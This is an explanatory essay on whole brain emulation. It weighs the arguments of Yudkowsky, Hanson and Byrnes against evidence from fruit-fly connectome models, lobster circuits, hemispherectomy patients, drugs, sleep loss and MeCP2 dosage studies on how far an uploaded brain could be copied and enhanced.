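An upload can save a copy of itself before each change and go back to it if the change does harm. Yudkowsky (1999) described this in a mailing-list post (*>H*), long before his 2009 essay. He said that if he were an upload, he would make backups and operate on a duplicate. He would begin with the connections between the brain's modules, which he expected to be simpler than the modules. He would also try to reprogram his visual cortex to model neurons instead of light, so that he could understand brain circuits as easily as people recognise objects.

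To illustrate how much backups help, suppose an upload needs twenty changes in a row, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing no harm. Without backups, the chance of getting through all twenty unharmed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

With backups, the project can discard every change that goes wrong. Even if only one proposed change in ten is sound, the project will find twenty sound ones in an average of 200 trials. Backups work very well against failures that testers can see, although the copies that fail are still harmed.

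But the tests might miss 1 percent of harmful changes. If 100 of every 1,000 proposed changes are sound and 900 are harmful, 9 harmful ones will pass. The project will then accept 109 changes, about 8 percent of them harmful. The chance that twenty accepted changes are all sound is (100/109)²⁰, or about 18 percent. That is not much better than the 12 percent chance with no backups and changes that are each 90 percent likely to be safe.

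The following table gives the chance that all twenty accepted changes are sound, for different starting assumptions.

| Proposed changes that are sound | Average trials needed with perfect tests | Tests miss 0.1% of harmful changes | Tests miss 1% | Tests miss 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |
| 50% | 40 | 98% | 82% | 15% |
| 10% | 200 | 84% | 18% | almost none |
| 1% | 2,000 | 15% | almost none | almost none |

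Hidden faults hardly matter if engineers usually propose sound changes, but they are a serious problem if engineers are guessing, because nearly every change they test is then harmful and even good tests will miss some of the harmful ones. Backups let a project use trial and error in place of understanding, but the more it does so, the better its tests have to be.

A few hidden faults might be tolerable. In the example with an 18 percent chance of complete success, the average upload ends up with between one and two harmful changes, which could be as minor as a worse memory for faces or much more serious. Yudkowsky warned that some forms of madness might take a while to appear in a test copy, and that a mind might not notice its goals shifting slightly with each change.

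Backups can help with slow madness if the project has kept every version. Suppose an upload breaks down years after its twentieth change. The engineers can run the version saved after the tenth change for the same number of years. If that version also breaks down, the fault lies in the first ten changes, and otherwise it lies in the last ten. They can then keep halving the range and find the responsible change within five tests, provided that a single change is to blame. Removing that change would also remove the later improvements that depended on it, and the tests would use a lot of computing, though little calendar time.

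A shift in goals is harder to deal with because the altered mind may still work well, pass every test and prefer its new goals. One reader of the 2009 essay saw no problem, since people's values change throughout life and they are usually happy with the result. Another replied that learning new values is very different from deleting one's empathy, even if the person who remains has no regrets. A backup helps in such a case only if somebody recognises a reason to restore it.

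The example also assumed that the twentieth change is as likely to succeed as the first, which contradicts the fourth premise. Suppose that every failure is detected and that the first change has an even chance of success. If each accepted change cuts the chance for the next by a quarter, finding twenty successful changes takes about 1,900 trials. If each cuts it by half, it takes about 2.1 million. At ten years of upload time per trial and $200,000 per year of upload time, the totals are about $3.8 billion and $4.2 trillion. A government could afford the first, but the second is more than almost any government spends in a year.

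On the other hand, each improvement might make the upload better at choosing the next one, which would raise the chance of success. Yudkowsky called unassisted enhancement "a desperate race against madness". The outcome depends on whether the upload's skill at choosing changes grows faster than its brain's tolerance for them runs out, and nobody has evidence on either rate.

### Robustness, proportion and gradual change

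Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought he had underestimated the brain. One objected that living systems usually cope with chemical imbalances, and cited a 2007 review by the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who called robustness a fundamental characteristic of biological systems. The same reader thought this robustness would also make enhancement difficult, since a system that resists accidental disturbances will also resist deliberate ones. An altered brain might then drift back to normal instead of going mad. Engineers could switch off the correcting mechanisms in an upload, but this would also remove its protection against other disturbances.

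Another reader argued that evolution tends to produce modular organs, which is why surgeons can transplant a kidney even though kidneys didn't evolve to be transplanted. A kidney does much the same job in any body and has few connections to the rest of it. The frontal cortex exchanges signals with much of the brain, so it is a less promising part to replace.

Hanson, who also took part in the discussion, proposed changes that would keep the brain's parts in balance. He thought speeding up every part by the same factor should clearly work. He thought adding neurons to every region in the same proportion would probably work too, and that engineers could then find better relative sizes by trial and error. Evolution could do little to change how fast neurons were or how many fit in a skull, so the lack of faster or larger brains is not evidence that they would fail.

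Speeding up every part of an upload equally is harmless as long as its surroundings speed up by the same amount. Another reader pointed out that if they don't, the upload may have trouble learning which events belong together, because the brain learns this partly from the time between them.

Uniform growth can't keep every proportion the same. Suppose engineers double the number of neurons in every region. If each neuron keeps the same number of synapses, it connects to half as large a share of the brain. If it keeps connecting to the same share, it needs twice as many synapses, and the brain as a whole needs four times as many. Each neuron would then also receive twice as much input, which could make it fire far too often unless the engineers weakened the synapses. Hanson's proposal avoids the imbalance that Deacon saw in Williams syndrome, but engineers would still have to decide which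 proportions matter. An adult's new neurons would also start without the connections that the old ones gained through a lifetime of learning.

Another suggestion was to enlarge the frontal cortex slightly, wait a few years for the brain to adapt, and then enlarge it again. The reader who proposed this pointed out that people often recover abilities after brain damage, and that the brain can put neglected regions to new uses. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, three years of adjustment would take about 26 hours, and twenty rounds would take about three weeks.

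In *Changing Emotions*, a follow-up posted the next day, Yudkowsky described a difficulty with gradual change. His example was turning a male brain into a female one. If the change were sudden, he wouldn't consider the resulting woman to be himself. A gradual change would pass through many intermediate brains, each of which would have to work, but evolution produced only the two end points. The problem is worse for an upgraded mind, because evolution hasn't produced the end point either.

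The brain's plasticity might do some of that design work by readjusting the other parts after each small change, much as retraining adjusts a network. This is probably the best reason to think the brain could tolerate more change than Yudkowsky expected. But plasticity would also make the hidden faults he worried about harder to find. A brain that compensates well for a harmful change will pass tests that a less adaptable brain would fail, and the damage may not show until a later change leaves it unable to compensate.

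## Can a brain be copied well enough to work?

Copying an upload would be as easy as copying any other file. A computer can check every bit, so the millionth copy would match the first exactly. Errors would arise earlier, when engineers turn a physical brain into a file. The scan might miss a synapse, the software might join two branches that belong to different neurons, or the model might leave out a chemical that the brain depends on. Every copy would contain these mistakes.

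How accurate the file must be depends on what people want it for. Someone who hopes to go on living as an upload needs it to keep their memories and character. An intelligence explosion needs a competent researcher, who could be rather different from the person scanned. A project could start with a generic infant brain and raise it in a virtual world. At a thousand times human speed, 25 years of childhood and education would take about nine days. But this would work only if the model reproduced the brain's plasticity, which is one of the hardest things to copy.

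An intelligence explosion depends only on what a copied brain can do. Chalmers made this point in reply to people who object that a mind isn't the kind of thing a computer can copy, however good the scan. Searle, for example, compared thinking to digestion, and a perfect simulation of a stomach doesn't digest anything.

### What researchers have recorded, mapped and modelled

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed work on five animals. The following table shows how far it had got by September 2025.

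| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | about 150, for 16 minutes | about ten complete maps | zigzag crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | over 70,000, for two hours | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | some eye movements, holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | those in the upper third of the brain | complete | parts of feeding, grooming and vision |
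| Mouse | about 70 million | about a million, near the brain's surface | 0.2 percent of the brain | activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | about 100, for 10 to 20 minutes | 0.00007 percent of the brain | activity in very large networks with assumed wiring |

Even the fullest recordings miss a great deal. Most use a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires. The microscope that recorded 70,000 fish neurons took about one picture a second, and a neuron can fire dozens of times in that second. Faster methods that track voltage have so far covered between a quarter and a third of the brain in a single fish.

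The human simulations are the largest but contain the least biological detail. A team in Japan simulated 68 billion neurons, about as many as the human cerebellum has, but had to use statistical rules to decide which ones to connect. The simulation tested whether computers can handle a network of this size, and did not copy anyone's brain. In the one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, people had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

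Wiring maps also leave out most of the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often far from where a neuron released them. The roundworm has only 300 neurons, but its genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that often act as neuromodulators. Researchers have identified 461 pairings between these neuropeptides and their receptors, but no simulation of the worm includes them.

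This omission matters. Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded the others to measure how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons were also releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

Plasticity is missing for a different reason. A connectome is a snapshot of the brain's connections, and nobody can tell from it how they would change. Researchers have to measure the rules for those changes in living tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on these rules for zebrafish, whose brains are otherwise among the easiest to study.

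Modellers also need wiring and activity data from the same animal. Up to half of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so if modellers combine one worm's wiring with another's activity, they may adjust their model to compensate for differences between the worms. Even when the data come from one animal, many combinations of model settings can produce the same activity. Researchers often can't identify the right combination just by watching a brain, so they have to stimulate neurons and see what happens.

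A wiring map makes such experiments far more manageable. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion possible pairs, but only 0.01 percent of them share a synapse. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, that leaves about two million pairs to measure.

Without a wiring diagram, modellers need far more data. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

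A human emulation can't rely on recording every neuron at once, since no foreseeable method could do that even in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger brains. The first human emulation would have to take nearly all its settings from dead tissue. Whether that can work depends on how much of a brain's behaviour its structure determines, which researchers have tested most thoroughly in the fruit fly.

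### How much a fly's wiring predicts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built about the simplest working model of a whole fly brain that anyone could make. It has 127,400 neurons, all with identical properties. Each one follows this equation:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back to a resting level *v₀* of −52 millivolts, and *T* is 20 milliseconds. The input *g* fades within a few milliseconds unless new signals arrive. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. This changes *g* in each target neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse connecting the two, raising it if the firing neuron is excitatory and lowering it if it is inhibitory. With these constants, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

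The team took every number except the 0.275 from earlier work or the connectome. They adjusted that constant until activating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts.

To test whether the wiring mattered, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Activating the sugar sensors made MN9 fire in every run with the real strengths, but in only one run out of 100 with the shuffled ones.

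The model also made some surprising predictions that were correct. One group of taste neurons, thought to attract flies to mildly salty food, suppressed feeding in the model, but not when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on live flies confirmed both results. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch sensors connect to the same neuron through similar numbers of synapses, 103 and 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the neuron, and recordings confirmed this.

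Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 percent matched the experiments. This figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Most of the predictions came from a test of 106 types of neuron, in which the team activated each type in live flies and watched whether the mouthparts moved. Only 14 types had any effect, so always guessing "no" would have been 87 percent accurate. The model was 95 percent accurate. It found ten of the 14 and raised one false alarm, which is much better than guessing. On the remaining predictions, its accuracy was 84 percent.

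The model's failures probably reflect features of real brains that it omits. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting one usually changes nothing. In a real brain, many neurons fire all the time, and inhibiting them can allow others to fire. The model therefore failed on a neuron called Phantom, which probably promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers blocked Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced, so it probably signals through these chemicals, which the model doesn't include.

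These results are good news for brain emulation, since such a crude model could easily have predicted nothing. But flies may be an unusually favourable case. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that wiring is very similar from one fly brain to the next and drives much of what flies do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. Using the same constant for every synapse can work in a circuit that evolution laid out, but it would probably erase much of what a human researcher spent decades learning, because that knowledge lies partly in the strengths of individual synapses.

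### The fly in the video

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after that announcement, explains how it works. Shiu, who now works at Eon, helped build it. The program repeats four steps:

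1. When the virtual fly tastes sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control steering, another controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
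4. Controllers in a ready-made model of a fly's body turn these commands into movements of its 87 joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the program returns to the first step.

The walking controllers had learned to imitate real flies before anyone connected them to the brain model, so the brain model didn't need to compute how to move each leg. The engineers also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. A fly has over a thousand such neurons, and Eon used only a few. A separate model of the fly's visual system also fed into the brain model, but Eon called its effect "decorative" because it hardly influenced the fly's behavior.

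Andregg said the virtual fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That matches the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that experiments confirmed, but those predictions were about neurons and simple responses in a model without a body. Nobody has shown that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91 percent of the time. Andregg acknowledged that it can't form long-term memories, because the brain model has no plasticity. Eon adds in its technical account that hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing, and that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

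The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the simulated fly's behavior came mostly from its ready-made body. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, points out that a body already able to balance, walk and groom will turn almost any input, perhaps even random signals, into fly-like behavior. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

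The objection is right about the video but slightly overstated about the brain model. Shiu's shuffling test suggests that with random connection strengths, the sugar signal would rarely have reached MN9, so the fly would rarely have eaten. The real wiring therefore helped by linking each sensation to a suitable command. But a programmer could do the same with three rules, groom when dusty, eat when there is sugar, and otherwise walk toward food, and a viewer couldn't tell the difference.

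The foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing. It would check, for instance, whether the emulation has the same internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing, and whether it has the memories of an individual fly. Eon's fly would fail the memory test, because its synapses all follow one general rule and it can't learn. Eon's model is built from one fly's wiring, but by the definition used throughout the debate, nobody has yet uploaded that fly.

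### Adding the nerve cord

Part of the difficulty was that Eon's map stopped at the neck. A fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into movements of the legs and wings. Two newer maps include the cord. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first in June 2026. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the team found that local circuits often control a behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain.

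The second map, published in September, covers a male fly and contains over 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). Researchers can now compare male and female brains synapse by synapse, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

The nerve cord makes a more demanding test of emulation possible. Engineers can follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the motor neurons that drive the muscles. They could then remove the ready-made controllers and let the emulated nervous system move the legs by itself. If the model were wrong, the fly would visibly fall over.

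Nobody has passed this test yet. Soon after the male map came out, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and controlling robots. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't show a complete path from sensation to movement. One fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its maker said it had learned a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a trained program on top of the connectome, and the program was flexible enough that it could have learned the task with almost any wiring underneath. The new maps still don't show how strong each synapse is, how long it takes to act or the electrical properties of each neuron, and balancing a fly on six legs would probably depend on all of these.

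### Errors that average out and errors that don't

An emulation of a human brain would contain a huge number of small errors, and whether they matter depends mostly on whether they are independent. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equally strong inputs, and the scan gets each one wrong by an independent random amount, typically 30 percent. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will mostly cancel and the total will typically be off by about 1 percent. But if the scan makes every input 10 percent too strong, the total will be 10 percent too high however many inputs there are.

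Real neurons are more sensitive than this because they receive inhibition as well as excitation, and the two nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 1,000 excitatory inputs and 900 inhibitory inputs of one unit each, the difference is 100 units. Underestimating the inhibition by 10 percent raises the difference to 190, almost double. Independent errors of 30 percent in all 1,900 inputs would typically change the difference by only about 13.

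Artificial neural networks keep working after engineers round off their connection strengths or delete many of them, which is encouraging for uploading. But rounding errors are mostly independent, while a missing neuropeptide shifts every neuron that responds to it in the same direction, much like the 10 percent error in inhibition. Drugs give an idea of how much this can matter. A tenth of a milligram of LSD, which acts mainly on one type of serotonin receptor, can alter a person's perception for hours.

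But LSD also affects small samples of brain tissue, so if an emulation's neurons all behaved as though they were on LSD, engineers could notice by comparing a small piece of the model with a small piece of living brain, without running the whole emulation. They could do this even for human brains, since surgeons sometimes remove tissue that researchers keep alive for experiments. Mechanisms that act only at certain times are harder to catch. A model could pass every test against a slice of tissue and still lack a chemical that matters only during deep sleep or prolonged stress.

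Engineers also have to decide which differences between a brain and its copy count as errors. In *Sensitivity to Perturbations In Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated that when one neuron in a rat's cortex fires one extra time, it causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. Those spikes can affect further neurons, so if two otherwise identical brains differed by a single spike, they would soon be firing in different patterns.

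An upload doesn't need to match the original brain spike for spike. Any error would make the copy diverge from the original, but a single extra spike would make the original diverge just as quickly from what it would otherwise have done. Extra spikes must happen constantly, and the brain copes with them. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex can't depend much on the exact timing of spikes and probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire.

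Weather and climate differ in the same way. A tiny disturbance can change which day it rains next month without making the region any wetter. An upload and the person it came from might likewise answer the same question in different words, yet be equally patient, funny and good at chemistry. An independent error in one synapse mostly changes details like word choice, but a missing neuromodulator could change the upload's character, making it permanently anxious or uninterested in its work. Tests of an upload should therefore compare averages, habits and abilities. These tests take longer than comparing spikes directly, because it takes many observations to tell a change in character from a bad day.

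### Learning rules that run away

Errors in plasticity are more dangerous than errors in wiring because they build up. In Hebbian learning, a connection between two neurons gets stronger when they are active together. The stronger connection then makes them active together more often, which strengthens it again. Many versions of the rule also weaken connections when activity is low, which can reduce activity further until the neurons fall silent.

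Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017) examined this problem in *The Temporal Paradox of Hebbian Learning and Homeostatic Plasticity*. Brains have processes that push activity back toward normal, and biologists had usually thought these kept learning stable. But the processes that experimenters have measured take hours or days, while Hebbian learning can change a connection within minutes or less.

Suppose a group of neurons is 1 percent more active than the level at which the strengthening and weakening of their connections balance, and that the gap doubles every minute. After seven minutes the neurons are more than twice as active as they should be. If they start 1 percent below the balance point instead, they fall silent in about the same time. A correction that takes a day would come too late in either case. Zenke and colleagues therefore argued that brains must also have stabilising processes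 that work much faster.

An emulation could have perfect wiring and the correct Hebbian rule, yet have the equivalent of a seizure within minutes because its makers left out one of these faster processes. The fly models avoid this problem because they don't learn, but an upload doing research would have to learn, since someone who forms no lasting memories can't work on a problem for a year.

A seizure would at least be obvious. If the rule were only slightly wrong, the upload might work normally for months while old memories faded too fast or a few habits grew too strong. Running the upload at high speed would help engineers find such faults sooner.

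Unlike wiring, learning rules probably don't differ much from person to person. A human brain has far fewer kinds of synapse than synapses, and each kind can follow one rule. Scientists could work out the rules from animals and donated tissue over many years, then use them in every upload. If they got the stabilising processes right, those processes would also correct some scanning errors by bringing neurons that were too active or too quiet back to their usual levels.

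### Do engineers have to understand the brain first?

Hanson's comparison with porting software implies that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that this is plausible because the brain evolved to process signals, and a signal processor works reliably only if the parts that carry signals are well insulated from other activity around them. Most of a neuron's biology should therefore make little difference to what the neuron computes, and a model could leave it out. He points to artificial ears, which let deaf people hear without reproducing the cells they replace.

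Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, takes the opposite side in *Randal Koene on brain understanding before whole brain emulation* (2021). (Koene is a neuroscientist and a founder of Carboncopies.) Only some of the complicated chemistry in cells matters for thinking, and Byrnes doubts that engineers could tell which parts matter without knowing what the circuits are for. He argues that the first emulation will almost certainly not work, and that people who don't understand it will have little idea how to fix it. He expects that by the time researchers know enough to succeed, they could already have used that knowledge to build an AI that learns as the brain does. He thinks this would be easier because the brain's learning methods are much simpler than everything a person has learned with them.

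The fly gives each of them some support. Shiu and colleagues built a model without a theory of feeding, and it identified most of the neurons involved even though it ignored the shapes of neurons and most of their chemistry. Hanson would expect that. But when the model was wrong about Phantom and Usnea, they could suggest why only because earlier experiments had shown what those neurons do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the human circuits for planning an experiment or noticing a flaw in a proof.

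Artificial ears are weaker evidence for Hanson's view than they seem, because engineers understood the ear's job well. The ear turns different pitches into signals in different nerve fibres, and engineers could leave out its biology because they knew which signals the nerve needed.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Hanson accepts that engineers need a good model of every type of cell and synapse, but they can get one by comparing parts of the emulation with living tissue, without knowing what the parts contribute to thought. These comparisons would be enough if every serious fault showed up in a single cell or a small circuit. Byrnes's argument applies to faults that appear only when the whole brain is running. For example, an upload might be unable to concentrate even though all its neurons pass their tests. Engineers could look for a fix by trial and error,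 but they might have thousands of settings to test, and they would be experimenting on someone who might be suffering.

The answer also affects how easily uploads could be improved. If Hanson is right, engineers could get an upload working without understanding how it works. If Byrnes is right, they would have to learn a lot about which circuits do what, which would make the upload much easier to improve. Uploads would then be harder to create but easier to make smarter, although the same knowledge might already have produced an AI that made them unnecessary.

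## How much change does a brain tolerate?

Engineers with a faithful upload could try to make it smarter, and their progress would depend on how much they could change before it stopped working. Nobody has an upload to test this on, but biologists have altered nervous systems for decades. They have changed the settings of model circuits, doubled the dose of single genes and grown animals with extra cortex. Surgeons have removed or disconnected half of a child's cortex to stop seizures. Some of these changes did surprisingly little harm, while some that look much smaller were fatal.

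### Many settings, one rhythm

A small cluster of neurons moves the muscles of a lobster's stomach in a repeating three-part pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a computer model to find out how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. The model has three neurons that take turns firing, connected by seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to overwhelming, and made five or six versions of each neuron. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

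About 20 percent of the circuits fired in the right order. Some 2.2 percent, or 452,516 circuits, also fell within the range of 99 real lobsters on all 15 features the team measured. These circuits had little else in common. They included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh had to be weak in nearly all of them. A newer modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), found similar variety. Its circuits produced much the same rhythm even though seven of their 15 settings ranged over more than 94 percent of the values allowed.

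Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that many different arrangements do the same job. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to alter a brain, because there is no single correct design to preserve. But nearly 98 percent of the lobster circuits failed to match the real animals. Many working arrangements can exist even if most random changes to them cause failure, just as English has thousands of five-letter words but changing two letters of one at random usually produces nonsense.

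*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) measured how random changes affect a working circuit. The researchers built 100 models that each produced a normal rhythm with different settings. Each model had 27 settings for the electrical currents inside its neurons and seven for its synapses. The researchers changed all the settings of one kind at once, each by a random amount up to a chosen limit, and repeated this 1,000 times for each limit. Fewer circuits kept their rhythm as the limit increased.

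All 100 models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons. In one model, the team varied settings two at a time, from zero to double their original values. The rhythm survived in 49 to 58 percent of combinations when they varied two of a neuron's currents, and in 62 to 94 percent when they varied two synapses. If the same were true of a human brain, engineers would be safer adjusting an upload's connections than making its neurons more excitable. However, every synapse in the model was inhibitory, and the team warned that circuits dominated by excitation might behave differently.

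In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how real animals are built. But Prinz and colleagues cite measurements from real animals in which the same current in the same neuron differed severalfold between individuals.

In experiments on living crabs, Marder's laboratory found that the pyloric rhythm speeds up as the tissue warms but keeps the same relative timing from 7 to 23 degrees Celsius, roughly the range the crabs meet in the sea. Above 23 degrees, the rhythm often breaks down. This is what Yudkowsky's first premise predicts, since the circuit works in the conditions the crabs' ancestors faced and often fails just beyond them.

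*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that circuits with identical behavior can also differ in ways that only a disturbance reveals. An altered upload might therefore work normally in ordinary conditions but fail under stress, so engineers would also have to test it when it was tired, frightened or ill.

### Living with half a cortex

Some children have epilepsy so severe that surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues scanned six adults who had the operation between the ages of three months and 11 years (*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, 2019). Their scores for verbal comprehension ranged from 91 to 118, on a scale where the average is 100. Their scores for perceptual reasoning, such as working with shapes, were lower, from 72 to 95.

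The team measured which regions of the remaining hemisphere became active together while the participants rested. In healthy people these regions form seven networks, which handle functions such as vision, movement and attention. All seven were present in the patients, and the links within each network were about as strong as in 1,482 healthy people. But in four of the six patients, the links between networks were stronger, on average, than in 95 percent of healthy people.

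Some people can hold a normal conversation after losing half their cortex, so it is hard to maintain that brains work only within narrow limits. But Kliemann and colleagues deliberately chose people who were doing well, and many patients are not. In hemimegalencephaly, one hemisphere grows too large and causes severe epilepsy. *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* reports that earlier studies found moderate or severe intellectual disability in 70 to 92 percent of such patients long after surgery.

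The operation may not have caused all of this. The patients' brains were abnormal before surgery, and years of seizures may have damaged the healthy side too. In a 2024 study of 44 people with another disease, cited in *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis*, 64 percent had stable cognitive function after the operation. Those patients kept most of the ability they still had before surgery, despite losing a hemisphere.

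The remaining hemisphere doesn't seem to have enough room for all the abilities that two hemispheres support. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (Bisten, Grün and colleagues, 2025) reports on 22 people with one working hemisphere. Some had verbal IQs at least ten points higher than their nonverbal IQs, a pattern called crowding because language seems to have displaced other abilities. Their median IQs were 85.5 verbal and 64.5 nonverbal, compared with 71.5 and 73.5 for the others.

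Crowding is a point in favour of enlarging brains, because if abilities compete for cortex when there is too little, a brain with extra cortex might be able to do more. But most of these patients lost the hemisphere, or the use of it, while they were still growing up, so the rest of the brain could develop around the loss. Adults may adapt too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who was high-functioning six years after a stroke and surgery had left him with one hemisphere. He also had stronger links between all seven networks. He is only one patient, and most adults with strokes of that kind do much worse.

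### Drugs and sleepless nights

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a narrow range was that a slight chemical imbalance seems to be enough to cause psychosis. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors (channels in synapses that help the brain learn), can produce similar symptoms in healthy volunteers. *Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms and Implications for Its Therapeutic Use* (Beck, Hindley and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 studies with 725 healthy participants, all given less than an anaesthetic dose.

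Ketamine raised the volunteers' total symptom scores by about 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average volunteer on ketamine had worse symptoms than about 93 percent of volunteers on a placebo. The team found signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished, but allowing for this reduced the effect only to 1.37 standard deviations.

This effect is large, but so is the disturbance, since ketamine interferes with one of the brain's most important receptors in many regions at once. The volunteers' symptoms also went away. The ketamine studies therefore show that a strong chemical disturbance can temporarily derange a brain, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

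Sleep loss can also cause hallucinations and delusions, but more slowly. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies with 760 healthy participants. Many of the studies are decades old, because experiments that keep people awake for more than two nights are now considered unethical. Within 24 to 48 hours, people became anxious and irritable, and objects seemed to change size or move. Complex hallucinations and confused thinking began after 48 to 90 hours, and delusions after 72 hours. One man came to believe that the other participants were planning to stab him with a penknife.

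The share of people with such symptoms varied widely between studies. In the largest study, 11 percent of 350 soldiers reported distorted perceptions or hallucinations during 112 hours awake, while all 27 students in another study did so during 100 hours awake. Normal sleep cured the psychotic symptoms in many cases, but not all.

Sleep loss fits Yudkowsky's idea that a brain can use up its tolerance, because each further day awake makes the symptoms worse. It would also be easy to detect in an upload. If engineers removed an upload's sleepiness without replacing whatever sleep does, the first delusions might appear after three days of its experience, which would take about four minutes at a thousand times human speed.

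### Twice as much of one protein

The brain needs close to the right amount of MeCP2, a protein that regulates thousands of genes. People with too little working MeCP2 develop Rett syndrome, a severe disorder with intellectual disability and epilepsy (*Comprehensive assessment reveals numerous clinical and neurophysiological differences between MECP2-allelic disorders*, 2025). People with an extra copy of the gene develop a different severe disorder that also includes both symptoms.

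*Mild overexpression of MeCP2 causes a progressive neurological disorder in mice* (2004) describes mice that made about twice the normal amount of the protein MeCP2. The effects began at around ten weeks, and at first they looked like an enhancement. The mice were better than normal at learning movements and at remembering places where something had happened to them. Synapses in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, also changed strength more readily. After 20 weeks, the mice began to have seizures and became sluggish. About 30 percent had died by one year.

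Anyone who had tested these mice at 12 weeks would have called the change a success. The ten weeks between improvement and seizures are about a tenth of a mouse's life, equivalent to around eight years for a person. An upload project that tested each alteration for one year of the upload's experience would miss a fault this slow, but a ten-year test would catch it.

The safe range is narrow on the low side too. *Single-dose administration of therapeutic divalent siRNA targeting MECP2 prevents lethality* (Hariharan, Summers and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which normal mice with only 20 to 30 percent less MeCP2 became anxious. The team treated mice that made about eight times the normal amount. Half of the mice with this excess that went untreated had died by 32 weeks of age. All those given one injection of the better of two drugs survived to 40 weeks, when the survival data end.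 Their nest building returned to normal, but they remained overactive.

Some of the harm from too little MeCP2 is also reversible. *MeCP2 Dosage Control in Rett Syndrome* (2026) reports that when researchers switched the gene back on in adult mice that lacked it, the mice's existing symptoms improved. Doctors are now testing gene therapies that limit their own dose. *Precision Therapeutics for Monogenic Epilepsies* (2026) reports a company's interim results from 12 people with Rett syndrome, all of whom gained or regained at least one developmental milestone. Brains can evidently spend a long time at the wrong dose and still recover some of what they lost.

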